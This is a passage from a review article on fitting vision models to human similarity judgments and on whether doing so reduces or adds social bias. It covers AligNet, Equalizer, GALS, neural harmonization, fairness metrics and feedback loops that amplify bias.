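| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

For ViT-B, about 20 of the 32 points came from copying a stronger model, and the human judgments added the other 12. For DINOv2, copying the unaligned teacher reduced agreement, so the human judgments account for the whole improvement. Across all seven students, using the aligned teacher added 8 to 19 points.

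All the aligned models scored above the 62% agreement among people. Individuals have their own reasons for choosing a picture, so a model fitted to many people's answers can predict the common choice more reliably than any one person makes it. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the models judge similarity better than people.

Gains on fine triplets were smaller, and DINOv1 stayed at 62.9%. On class-boundary triplets, several models agreed with people about 90% of the time even before alignment. The aligned models also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On coarse triplets, alignment raised the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

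In a separate check, 49 people rated the similarity of 200 pairs of pictures on which two versions of ViT-B disagreed most, one trained with the aligned teacher and the other with the unaligned one. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned version's similarities and at −0.12 with the unaligned version's. The unaligned version seemed to separate pictures of the same kind of object because of colour or style. However, the instructions were to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured a model that does the same. The result shows that alignment moved the model towards one of the ways people compare pictures.

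### Learning from one example, and harder pictures

A more human-like layout should help a model learn a new category quickly. A single lizard labelled "animal" is a useful guide to other animals if the model places lizards near them, but not if it places lizards near ferns.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with one labelled example per category, using four models and ten image datasets. The aligned models were more accurate than the originals in 32 of the 40 comparisons. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the aligned DINOv2 was 2.7 times as accurate as the original.

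The aligned models were also more robust. In one group of tests, a model learned a broad category from some of its members and had to recognise others, such as poodles after learning "dog" from Dalmatians. Every type of model improved on these tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models often misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The improvements did not extend to every model or task. Alignment made SigLIP slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. It had a negligible or even harmful effect on such robustness tests for SigLIP2, a newer and already stronger version. DINOv1 became worse at judging which distorted version of a small image patch looked closer to the original. That task depends on fine visual detail, whereas the THINGS answers mainly concern kinds of object.

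Most of the improvement in the one-example tests remained when the teacher had not been aligned with people, so it came largely from copying a strong model rather than from human judgments. The aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. The researchers report this comparison for one-example learning but not for ImageNet-A, so we can't tell how much of the 9.5 points there came from human judgments and how much from the rest of the method.

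### Why a little alignment might not help

Earlier studies disagreed about whether human-like models perform better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* offers a possible explanation: performance may first fall and then rise as alignment increases.

The argument treats learning as communication. A teacher tries to tell a student about a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a fern?" The student interprets each answer using its own layout. Let ε be the share of comparisons on which the two layouts disagree. Each answer then carries at most

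C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With perfect agreement, C is 1. If the layouts disagree on 10% of comparisons, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and at 30% it needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless. But if they disagree on 90%, the student can reverse every answer and learn as quickly as it would at 10%.

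To test the prediction, the researchers compared 491 existing vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Each model had to learn 100 categories of small images from 1 to 80 examples per category. Models with high or low alignment did better than those with moderate alignment, even after allowing for their performance on ImageNet. The most aligned models were also more robust to unusual photographs and to drawings of familiar objects.

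The evidence that highly aligned models learn well is stronger than the theory's explanation of why poorly aligned models can too. That explanation requires a model to disagree with people systematically, as if it had reversed their judgments. The least aligned model in the AligNet study agreed with people on 34.8% of THINGS triplets, when guessing would give 33.3%. That is close to the theory's worst case, where the answers are useless. The two studies used different pictures and measures of alignment, but poorly aligned models may well succeed for reasons other than reversing people's answers.

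Comparing existing models also can't show that alignment caused the better performance, because the models differ in other ways. AligNet provides better evidence of causation because it changes the alignment of a given model. The U-shaped curve still suggests that moving a model part of the way towards human judgments could make it worse at a task.

### What happens to social bias?

Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test the AligNet models for gender or ethnic bias. The reported gains for gLocal are in few-example learning and anomaly detection, and the study of 491 models covered few-example learning and robustness. None of these results shows whether an aligned model would label more or fewer cooks as women.

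The pictures behind the human judgments are also poorly suited to the question. THINGS contains pictures of objects, chosen because people can easily name the main object in each one. The Levels test and the new AligNet triplets use ImageNet, where people may appear in pictures labelled for their clothes or the instrument they are playing. The AligNet study does not report how many of its pictures show people, and its triplets were not designed to compare a woman at a stove with a man at a stove.

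The robustness results give some reason for optimism. A model that groups lizards with animals instead of plants is relying less on texture, colour or background, and a model that relies less on background might be less likely to infer a cook's gender from the kitchen. But the robustness tests only show that some shortcuts have weakened, and a model can get much better at recognising lizards while still associating women with kitchens.

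Moving broad categories apart doesn't necessarily remove such a link either. AligNet generally moved living things closer together and further from non-living ones. Suppose that in a model, pictures of kitchens have a similarity of 0.35 to pictures of women and 0.30 to pictures of men. If alignment lowers both by 0.10, both groups are further from kitchens, but the gap between them is still 0.05. The association tests that Steed and Caliskan used depend on such gaps.

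The penalty on changes to the student could also preserve its existing associations. If the object triplets don't push women and kitchens apart, training may leave that part of the representation unchanged, because changing it would add to the penalty. The penalty doesn't guarantee that bias stays the same, however, since a small change in parameters can still have a large effect on particular outputs. gLocal could also preserve existing associations, because it is designed to keep most pictures' nearest neighbours. Its changes are concentrated in the directions along which the representations vary most, so its effect on a gender association may depend on whether the association lies in those directions.

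Students could even acquire new associations from the teacher. SigLIP learned from captioned web pictures, and similar models such as CLIP associate groups of people with social stereotypes. When an AligNet triplet includes a person, the probabilities come from SigLIP's original training combined with a correction learned mostly from human judgments about ordinary objects. A student that originally learned from pictures without captions, such as DINOv2, might therefore pick up associations from web captions, even though the answers it learns from are presented as approximations of human judgment.

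A little indirect evidence suggests that human-like similarity judgments and human-like bias can occur together. Sirotkin and colleagues found no biases in a rotation network, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network of this type was one of the least human-like of those trained without labels. Two contrastive networks, a more biased type, were more human-like than several alternatives. But a network trained to solve picture jigsaws also agreed poorly with people, although the related task of locating image patches had produced one of the most biased networks. The pattern is too weak to predict what happens when a developer adds human judgments to a particular model.

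The AligNet paper warns that "human judgment is full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies" and that perfect alignment may not always be desirable. It adds that similarity judgments may vary between individuals and cultures. The participants in Levels were English speakers with an average age of about 32, recruited through one online platform. Their agreement that a lizard is more like a dog than a fern probably generalises, but similarity judgments about people could introduce biases.

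Researchers could use the study's design to test whether human judgments add gender bias or reduce it. They could train one copy of the base model with the unaligned teacher and another with the aligned teacher, then measure gender bias in the base model and both students. Comparing the base model with the first student would show the effect of copying SigLIP, and comparing the two students would show the effect of the human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their aligned models, so other researchers can already make part of this comparison.

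## Can human guidance stop a model from relying on gender and other shortcuts?

People can tell a model which parts of a picture to use as evidence, and models trained this way are less likely to infer a person's gender from the surroundings. But some of the improvement doesn't come from human guidance, and some of these models got worse in other ways.

### When the person is hidden

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced Equalizer, the captioning model that Hirota and colleagues later found to amplify bias across whole captions. Equalizer was meant to write "woman" because of the person in the picture, not because of an umbrella. Burns and colleagues used COCO's outlines of people to make a second copy of each picture with a flat patch of colour over the person.

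They then added two penalties to the usual one for wrong words. The first applies when the person is hidden. Nothing left in the picture is proper evidence of gender, so "man" and "woman" should be equally likely:

C = |p(woman) − p(man)|

If the model sees only a slope and a snowboard but gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. The second penalty applies when the person is visible. For a picture of a woman, it is

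F = p(man) / (p(woman) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the penalty is about 0.4. Because F compares only the two gendered words, the model can still choose "person" when it is unsure. Training minimises the usual caption penalty plus 10C plus F.

The control was the same captioning model, trained further on the same pictures without C or F. On a test set with about three men for every woman, the share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.8% to 7.0%. On a set with equal numbers of men and women, it fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. The table shows how the two models described people in the first test set.

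| Pictures of | Model | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Control | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Women | Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Men | Control | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Men | Equalizer | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

All of the improvement came from pictures of women. About half came from captions that now had the right gender, and the rest from captions that now used a neutral word like "person", which the researchers did not count as an error. Equalizer did more than avoid gendered words. When Burns and colleagues labelled each picture "man", "woman" or "neutral" according to what most of its five annotators had written, Equalizer's captions matched those labels more often than the other models' did.

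Simpler remedies did not work nearly as well. Showing the model as many women as men during training left the error rate at 12.9% on the first set and 18.3% on the balanced one. A tenfold penalty for getting a gendered word wrong gave error rates of 13.6% and 16.3%.

However, most of the reduction in errors did not depend on the outlines. A version trained with F but not C never saw a picture with the person hidden, yet its error fell to 7.6% on the first set and 10.1% on the balanced one. The outlines had a clearer effect on what the model wrote when people were hidden in the test pictures. The version without C then wrote "man" about 3.5 times as often as "woman", and the control's ratio was higher. Equalizer's ratio was about 2, so it guessed less from the surroundings but still did so.

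Amplification also fell for some objects. In the human captions for pictures with motorcycles, 40% of the people were described as men. The share was 81% in the control's captions and 65% in Equalizer's. Averaged over all objects, the gap between generated and human captions shrank from 0.193 to 0.147 for male words but hardly changed for female words.

### The rest of the caption

Hirota and colleagues retrained Equalizer and confirmed that it made fewer gender errors than its control (7.7% against 12.9%). But their measure of bias amplification across the whole caption rose from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine models they tested. The original amplification measure fell from 6.07 to 5.08 (multiplied by 100), while the directional measure from objects to gender rose from 2.08 to 3.05.

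Bias in the rest of the caption probably grew because a captioning model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. Once the model has correctly written "woman", it may continue with words that often follow "woman" in the training captions, whatever is in the picture. Hirota and colleagues tested two other captioning models on pictures with parts covered up. On their measure of caption bias, where unbiased captions would score 25, one of these models scored 44.4 on the original pictures and still scored 37.2 after they covered both the person and the object most strongly associated with gender. A lot of the bias must therefore come from the language side of the model, which guidance about where to look does not affect.

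Bhargava separated the two tasks to avoid this problem. One model learns from captions with the gender removed, so it writes "a person riding a bike". A second model uses only the part of the picture that contains the person to decide whether to replace "person" with "man" or "woman". Because gender is added last, it can't affect the other words. Bhargava reports that this approach did better than a popular captioning model on pictures chosen to go against the stereotypes. The second model can still learn from flawed gender labels, and it could still treat a dress as evidence of gender, which Burns and colleagues warn may not be appropriate for every application.

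### Guidance from a sentence

Outlining people in thousands of pictures is expensive. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaced the outlines with a short description of the task, such as "a photo of a bird". Their method, GALS, has three steps:

1. A person writes one or two such phrases for the whole dataset.
2. CLIP produces a map A for each training picture. The map is close to 1 where the picture fits the phrase and close to 0 elsewhere.
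3. A separate classifier trains on the pictures, with a penalty for relying on areas where A is low.

For m pictures, the training loss is

L = L_label + (λ/m) Σ |(∂y/∂x)(1 − A)|

Here L_label is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and ∂y/∂x is how much the classifier's output y would change if a pixel x changed slightly. If changing the water behind a duck would change the answer, the second term is large. The setting λ controls how much weight that term gets.

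The main test was Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto landscapes. In the harder version, every waterbird in the training pictures has water behind it and every landbird has land, so a classifier could label them all correctly from the background alone. The test pictures include all four combinations of bird and background, and researchers report accuracy on the combination with the lowest score, often waterbirds on land. On this measure, GALS beat the next-best method by 15 percentage points. When 5% of the training pictures broke the pattern, its lead was about 3 points.

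The gender test used COCO pictures and the phrase "a photo of a person". GALS mislabelled 22.6% of women as men, down from 28.6% for an unguided classifier, but it mislabelled 11.8% of men as women, up from 6.2%. The test set had equal numbers of men and women, so the overall error rate barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.2%. GALS still reduced one kind of bias, because its errors were more evenly split between women and men and it favoured "man" less strongly.

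Petryk and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. GALS works only if the shortcut and the real evidence are in different parts of the picture. It can keep a classifier from relying on a kitchen, but it can't separate a person's age from their race when both show in the same face. CLIP also learned from captioned web pictures, so its maps may carry stereotypes.

### Newer forms of guidance

For shortcuts that nobody can outline in a picture, *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of pictures that differ only in what shouldn't matter. To stop a hair-colour classifier from relying on gender, the researchers use image-editing software to make a male and a female version of the same portrait. Training makes the model's internal evidence for the two versions more similar. If the model still gives different answers for too many pairs, the method shrinks the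 ordinary training step so that the correction outweighs it. The pairs often make up less than 3% of the training data. The paper reports that the method made models more robust on the harder version of Waterbirds and on the hair-colour task.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, got above 90% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations in that version of Waterbirds. They paste each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the model's representations of the results. The backgrounds largely cancel out, so the average mostly reflects the object. The model then learns to produce that average for the object on any background. As few as 50 cut-outs gave most of the benefit. A control model that saw the same pasted pictures but learned from ordinary labels did worse, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the improvement. The test somewhat favors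 the method, however, because the cut-outs and backgrounds came from the same two collections as Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas also built a gender test with women in kitchens and men on construction sites, and report that their method reduced reliance on the background there too.

Other recent methods automate more of the guidance. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested a language-guided model on celebrity portraits in which hair colour was a shortcut for gender. Accuracy improved by 22% for blond men and 70% for women who weren't blonde, two combinations that were missing from the training data. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) uses a vision-language model to draw the attention maps from written prompts, so nobody has to mark any pictures. It reports the best results so far on handwritten digits whose colour is a shortcut. On a second set of digits,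 which like the first contains no people, its results are close to those of methods that need many more annotations.

*CAMAL* (2026) points out that a map of where a model "looks" can be misleading, because the highlighted area may have little influence on the answer. Better-looking maps are therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using a shortcut. Accuracy on pictures that break the pattern is stronger evidence, and most of these studies report it.

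### Copying where people look

All of these methods target a shortcut that someone has already identified. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tried the more general approach of making models rely on the same parts of a picture as people do.

The human data came from ClickMe, an online game. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem most important for recognising the object, and a neural network has to name the object from those parts alone. The game produced maps of the marked parts for about 196,000 ImageNet pictures. Because players were helping a network, the maps may partly reflect what helps a network. People mostly marked animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, and paid less attention to the surroundings than models did.

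Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks by the correlation between each network's maps and people's, as a share of the agreement among people. The best network scored 38%. Among the more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, which named 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, scored 22%.

Their *neural harmonizer* adds a term to ordinary training:

λ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖

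In this formula, g is the model's map and h is the human one. Pᵢ shrinks a map to the i-th level of coarseness, so the two maps must match in outline as well as in detail. The function z puts both maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only the areas of above-average importance. For a vision transformer, alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%.

The training also changed how the model used visual information. In a separate experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the picture became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, although its training had not included this task.

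Fel and colleagues suggest that human-like visual strategies could help correct the "insidious biases" of current models, but they did not test this for gender or any other social bias. A person trying to recognise a frying pan will probably mark the pan, but the ClickMe maps don't record what that person would use to guess the gender of whoever is holding it.

### Instruction or resemblance?

A sceptic could object that the reductions in gender bias came from ordinary engineering and have nothing to do with human-likeness, since somebody noticed a shortcut and made the model avoid it.

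One of Petryk and colleagues' own experiments supports the objection. They kept the Waterbirds training pictures but replaced "a photo of a bird" with phrases like "a photo of a landscape", then tested how well the classifier named the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 72.9% without guidance. The same method could therefore steer the classifier towards the background or away from it, depending on the phrase, whether or not the phrase described what people would naturally attend to.

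The objection is largely right about the evidence so far. Equalizer, GALS and the paired portraits all depend on someone's decision about what *should* count. Harmonization comes closest to testing resemblance to humans, but it has no results on social bias. These studies therefore give little support to the idea that making a model more human-like in general makes it less biased.

They still weaken the original dilemma's assumption that a model fitted to human judgments will copy human prejudice. People can often state a better rule than they follow. Someone who would assume a motorcyclist in a helmet is a man can still agree that the motorcycle isn't evidence of gender. A model trained on that rule could avoid the stereotype it would learn from the person's guesses.

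A rule only helps with shortcuts that someone has thought of. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) makes shortcuts a little easier to find. It picks out the training pictures on which a model is most confident, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real evidence. A vision-language model then compares explanations of the model's answers with a person's description of each class. Nobody has to label the pictures that contain a shortcut, but a person still has to describe what the model should use.

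### Training on disagreement

Human judgment can also show a model when to be unsure. In the usual kind of training, every picture has one correct label, even if people disagree about it. Peterson and colleagues used the disagreement instead, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019):

1. About 50 people sort each small picture into one of ten categories, all of them animals or vehicles.
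2. The researchers turn the answers into shares. If 30 people say "cat" and 20 say "dog", the target is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog.
3. A network that has already learned from single labels trains further on these shares.

The loss for a picture is −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the share of people who chose category k and qₖ is the network's probability for it. If the picture has only the single label "cat", the loss keeps falling as the network's probability for "cat" approaches 1. When the target is instead the shares of people's answers, say 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal those shares. A network that gives "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05 then has a loss of 1.23, compared with 0.67 for one that matches people's answers.

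Peterson and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, using the same kind of loss to measure how far each network's probabilities were from people's answers. Three networks trained on single labels scored between 0.46 and 0.54, and between 0.27 and 0.29 after further training on people's answers to each picture. Giving every picture in a category the same average shares was less effective (0.36 to 0.37), so it matters which pictures people find confusing. Drawing one person's answer at random each time worked as well as using the shares, which makes sense because the random answers average out to those shares.

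No one appears to have measured how this method affects bias amplification, and pictures of animals and vehicles couldn't show its effect on gender bias. It might help, because overconfidence can exaggerate a link between gender and an activity such as cooking, and training on people's disagreement should make a network less sure of a cook's gender when the picture leaves it unclear.

The benefit would probably be modest. Better probabilities don't stop a network from giving the more likely answer when it must give a single answer, and Hall and colleagues found that overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification.

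The answers themselves may be skewed too. Bhargava describes a COCO picture of a snowboarder whose gender can't be seen. Two of the five captions say "man", two say "woman", and one says "snowboarder". A model trained on these captions would learn to be unsure, as it should be. For a motorcyclist whose gender is also hidden, three captions say "man", two say "person" and none says "woman", so a model trained on them would learn the stereotype.

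### Asking people what to look for

Before training starts, people can point out stereotypes that a research team might miss. In *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, Hu and Strout (2018) asked online workers to each suggest three stereotypes that might affect a new collection of photographs. In the first version of the questionnaire, they asked for stereotypes about gender, race, class or anything else. Many of the 174 responses were too vague to use, and 16% of the suggestions had fewer than three words.

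The second version asked for situations that a photograph could show and listed obvious examples to avoid, such as a woman cooking. Only 5.4% of the 148 workers' answers were that short, and they spent about twice as long on the task. Clear instructions therefore produced fuller answers, at a cost of five cents a worker.

Hu and Strout analysed how varied the suggestions and the workers were, but they did not use the suggestions to collect a dataset and check whether a model trained on it was less biased. There is better evidence that crowds can recognise stereotypes. Hu and Strout cite a 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the gender associations in word embeddings aligned with crowd workers' judgments of what was stereotyped.

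### Who counts as alike?

Similarity judgments can also serve as a direct test of fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a system should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the system's decision about x, expressed as probabilities. D measures how far apart two decisions are, and d measures how much the two people differ in ways relevant to the decision. If a man and a woman applying for a loan differ by 0.05 in the ways that matter for repaying it, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. This requirement is called *individual fairness* because it protects each person, not only the average member of a group.

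We can't get d from the data, because past loan decisions show how the bank treated people, not who deserved the same treatment. Somebody has to judge that, in a task like the odd-one-out task but with the purpose made explicit. A volunteer might see two applicants as very different because one is a man and the other is a woman, but still judge them to be equally good risks.

Later researchers have tried to collect such judgments. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, notes that people find it easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third than to put a number on how different two applicants are. Her method relies mainly on these comparisons and asks for only a few exact distances to set the scale. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask people whether two particular individuals should receive the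 same treatment, then look for the most accurate model that respects the answers. They tried this with human participants on the COMPAS data about defendants.

This protection depends on how good the measure is. If a loan officer believes that women are riskier borrowers and puts the man and the woman 0.4 apart instead of 0.05, the inequality allows their chances of approval to differ by up to 40 percentage points.

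## When do human perceptual judgments bring in bias of their own?

Human judgments bring in bias when people let gender or ethnicity affect an answer that should depend on something else. Training can't separate prejudiced judgments from useful ones, so a model that fits both will apply both to new cases. Training can also make the bias worse. In one experiment, people's answers were skewed by 3 percentage points, and a network trained on them was skewed by 15.

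### From resemblance to prediction

Wynn and colleagues use a standard formula to predict the value of a new item from its similarity to items whose values the learner already has:

ŷ = kᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the known values, k lists the new item's similarity to each known item, and K is the table of similarities among the known items. If the known items are unrelated to one another, K makes no difference, and the prediction is the sum of the known values, each multiplied by the new item's similarity to the item with that value.

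If the known items are similar to each other, K⁻¹ keeps the formula from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a new item has a similarity of 0.3 to each of two known items, both with a value of 1. The plain sum is 0.6, but if the two known items have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the formula gives 0.6/1.8, or about 0.33.

An invented example shows how prejudice gets in. A program scores how likely the person in a photograph is to be an engineer. It has two known cases, a female nurse scored 0 and a male engineer scored 1, which it treats as uncorrelated. A new photograph shows a woman in a workshop.

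- People who go by gender rate her 0.6 like the nurse and 0.3 like the engineer. Her score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.
- People who go by activity rate her 0.2 like the nurse and 0.7 like the engineer. Her score is 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

The labels are correct and the formula is the same in both cases, so the 0.4 difference comes entirely from what people meant by "alike". If the first group rated a man in the same workshop 0.1 for similarity to the nurse and 0.8 for similarity to the engineer, he would score 0.8, which is 0.5 more than a woman doing the same work. With the second group's ratings, both would score 0.7.

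Wynn and colleagues use the formula to show that a learner's predictions generally get worse as its similarities diverge from its teacher's. Disagreement about how new items relate to known ones worsens predictions more than disagreement about the known items alone.

"Worse" here means further from what the teacher's own similarities predict. If the teacher goes by gender and gives the woman in the workshop 0.3, a program that also gives her 0.3 has no error, while one that gives her 0.7 has an error of 0.4. The theory explains why human-like similarities help a program learn human opinions, and since the same explanation applies to unfair opinions, it offers no protection against them.

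### Learning what people value

To test the theory, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, with 20 people for each quality.

The researchers then collected similarities between the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose from ten actions and received a reward close to the average human rating of its choice. It could learn from only 25 of the actions, and then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

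Programs with more human-like similarities did better on the new actions. For morality, human-likeness had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating of the chosen actions and −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. Both correlations were stronger (0.77 and −0.77) when the researchers looked only at similarities between new and known actions, as the theory predicts. Blending human similarities into each language model's own also improved performance, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different models.

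During learning, however, programs with more human-like similarities made slightly more choices with a morality rating below 50 (correlation 0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these programs chose more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer that people rated as very bad.

A control experiment replaced the human similarities with similarities based on the length of each description. On new actions, the program with human similarities made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds, and the one with length-based similarities made about 438. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based program did better during learning. Human-like similarities therefore help with learning some things but not others.

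The ten qualities included fairness and honesty, but also an action's effect on someone's popularity and perceived social status. On new actions, the link between human-like similarities and average rating was stronger for social status (0.55) than for honesty (0.41) or fairness (0.35). A program can use the same similarities to learn both what people think is right and what they admire, which they may admire for bad reasons.

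### Faces

The human answers behind AligNet are mostly about objects, so they reveal little about how people compare one another. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgments from 1,645 online workers, using a set of 4,921 faces. They told the workers to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background.

The odd-one-out questions were meant partly to avoid bias, since they don't ask anyone to name a category. Face datasets often rely on annotators to guess each person's gender and ethnicity from a fixed list, which can misdescribe people and leaves no room for mixed ancestry.

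Andrews and colleagues trained a network to predict the judgments from the pictures without any labels for gender, age or ethnicity, but these categories appeared anyway. The network needed 22 numbers to describe a face. When the researchers lined up faces from high to low on each number and asked people to describe the pattern, the descriptions included "male", "female", "black", "white", "east asian", "south asian", "elderly" and "young". Others concerned face shape, baldness and facial hair.

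Two of the 22 matched "smiling expression" and "neutral expression", although the workers were told to ignore expression. Perhaps smiling changes the apparent shape of a face, or people can't fully ignore something so noticeable. Either way, telling people to ignore gender may not keep it out of their similarity judgments.

For some purposes, a model should record that two people are both women, and noticing this isn't a prejudice. Andrews and colleagues use their 22 numbers to compare how different datasets represent people, which could help a developer notice that women are missing from a collection. The same similarities cause harm when they are used for a decision to which gender is irrelevant. In the engineer example, they would have the same effect as the ratings of the people who went by gender.

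The researchers' choice of faces may also have made group differences more prominent. They sampled evenly from 56 combinations of apparent gender, age and ethnicity, so many triplets must have mixed several groups. If a triplet instead showed three women of the same apparent age and ethnicity, a worker would have to compare them on other features.

First impressions, such as those Wolfe and colleagues compared with CLIP's associations, raise a different problem because people may be judging something they cannot see. An average rating of how trustworthy someone looks can be a very reliable measure of what people think and still be no evidence of whether that person keeps promises. If raters mark one ethnic group 10 points lower, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also mark that group 10 points lower, reproducing the bias without amplifying it.

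### Social scenes

Judgments about what people are doing might avoid some of these problems. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) collected 49,484 judgments on 250 three-second clips of everyday interactions between two people. They asked 245 participants to "focus on what the people are doing" and pick the odd one out of three clips.

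They then adjusted several video models to fit the answers. Their method pulls together the two clips that people considered alike and pushes the odd one out away. Several times in each pass through the data, it also compares the model's similarities with people's across a larger group of clips. The method changes fewer than 2% of a model's parameters.

Garcia and Isik measured the fit as the squared correlation between the model's similarities and people's on clips the model had not trained on. Because people's answers were not fully consistent, the highest score a model could be expected to reach was about 0.213. Training on people's judgments raised the score of one version of V-JEPA 2.1, a recent video model, from 0.058 to 0.165. Training the same model on similarities between written captions gave only 0.123, so the judgments contained information that the captions did not.

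Some of that information concerned qualities the participants had not been asked about. After the adjustment, a simple predictor could more accurately predict how positive an interaction was, how intense it was, and which person dominated. The participants had evidently considered these qualities when deciding which clips were alike. The model therefore represents social life more richly, but people's sense of who is dominant could depend on gender or ethnicity, and the model would learn that too.

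The model's attention also shifted from a single spot in each frame to both people, their gaze and their hands. This could reduce bias if the model attends less to the kitchen and so has less opportunity to infer gender from it. It could also increase bias if more attention to faces gives the model more opportunity to use gender as a clue to something else.

One result suggests that the adjusted model learned about interactions and not just appearances. Garcia and Isik tested it on animations in which two geometric shapes move as if helping or hindering each other. A predictor using the original model's representations was right 55% of the time, and one using the adjusted model's was right 81%, close to the level of agreement among people. The shapes have no gender or ethnicity, so the improvement must have come from information about movement.

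Garcia and Isik warn that models that reflect human perception "may also inherit human biases", and leave the analysis of those biases to later work. Their participants were recruited through a US university and had an average age of 19.5. Nobody has tested whether telling people to focus on activity produces less gender bias than asking them in general how similar pictures are. Such a test would require asking both questions about the same pictures.

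### A small skew grows

The clearest evidence that human judgments can introduce bias comes from a task with known correct answers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with a total of 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad and a happy expression in measured proportions, and exactly half of the sets were more sad.

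The participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a small but statistically significant skew. The rate was highest in the first block of trials, at 56.72%, and averaged 51.87% after that.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65.33% of them as "more sad." To find out why, they trained the same network on three other sets of labels.

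| Training labels | Labels correct | Skew in labels | Network correct | Network's skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The skew in the labels was the same in the last three rows, but the network exaggerated it only when the labels were unreliable. Forced choice explains the extreme case. When the labels are random, the faces contain no clue to them, so "sad" is always the likelier answer and a network that has to choose will pick it. People's answers were less noisy than random labels, but they were still wrong for more than a third of the sets.

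The network that learned from people was slightly more accurate than they were, at 66% against 63%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The amplification depended on noise as well as prejudice, so clearer pictures or longer viewing times might reduce it even if people kept the same 3-point skew, although Glickman and Sharot did not test this.

### People learn from the network

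The next stage of the experiment tested whether the network influenced people in turn. Another 50 people practised the task alone for 150 trials and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same set, and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed theirs 32.72% of the time.

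The important measure was participants' first answer, before they saw the network's. On average, they now chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.72% in the first block to 61.44% in the last. Their own judgment had therefore become more biased, rather than their merely deferring to the network on particular trials.

Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people to check whether people would have the same effect on one another. A new group of 50 saw 100 sets with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original group. Another 50 people then did the task while seeing this group's answers. They answered "more sad" 51.45% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, and the rate did not rise over time. They changed their answers in 11.27% of cases when someone disagreed,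 much less often than participants had when the network disagreed.

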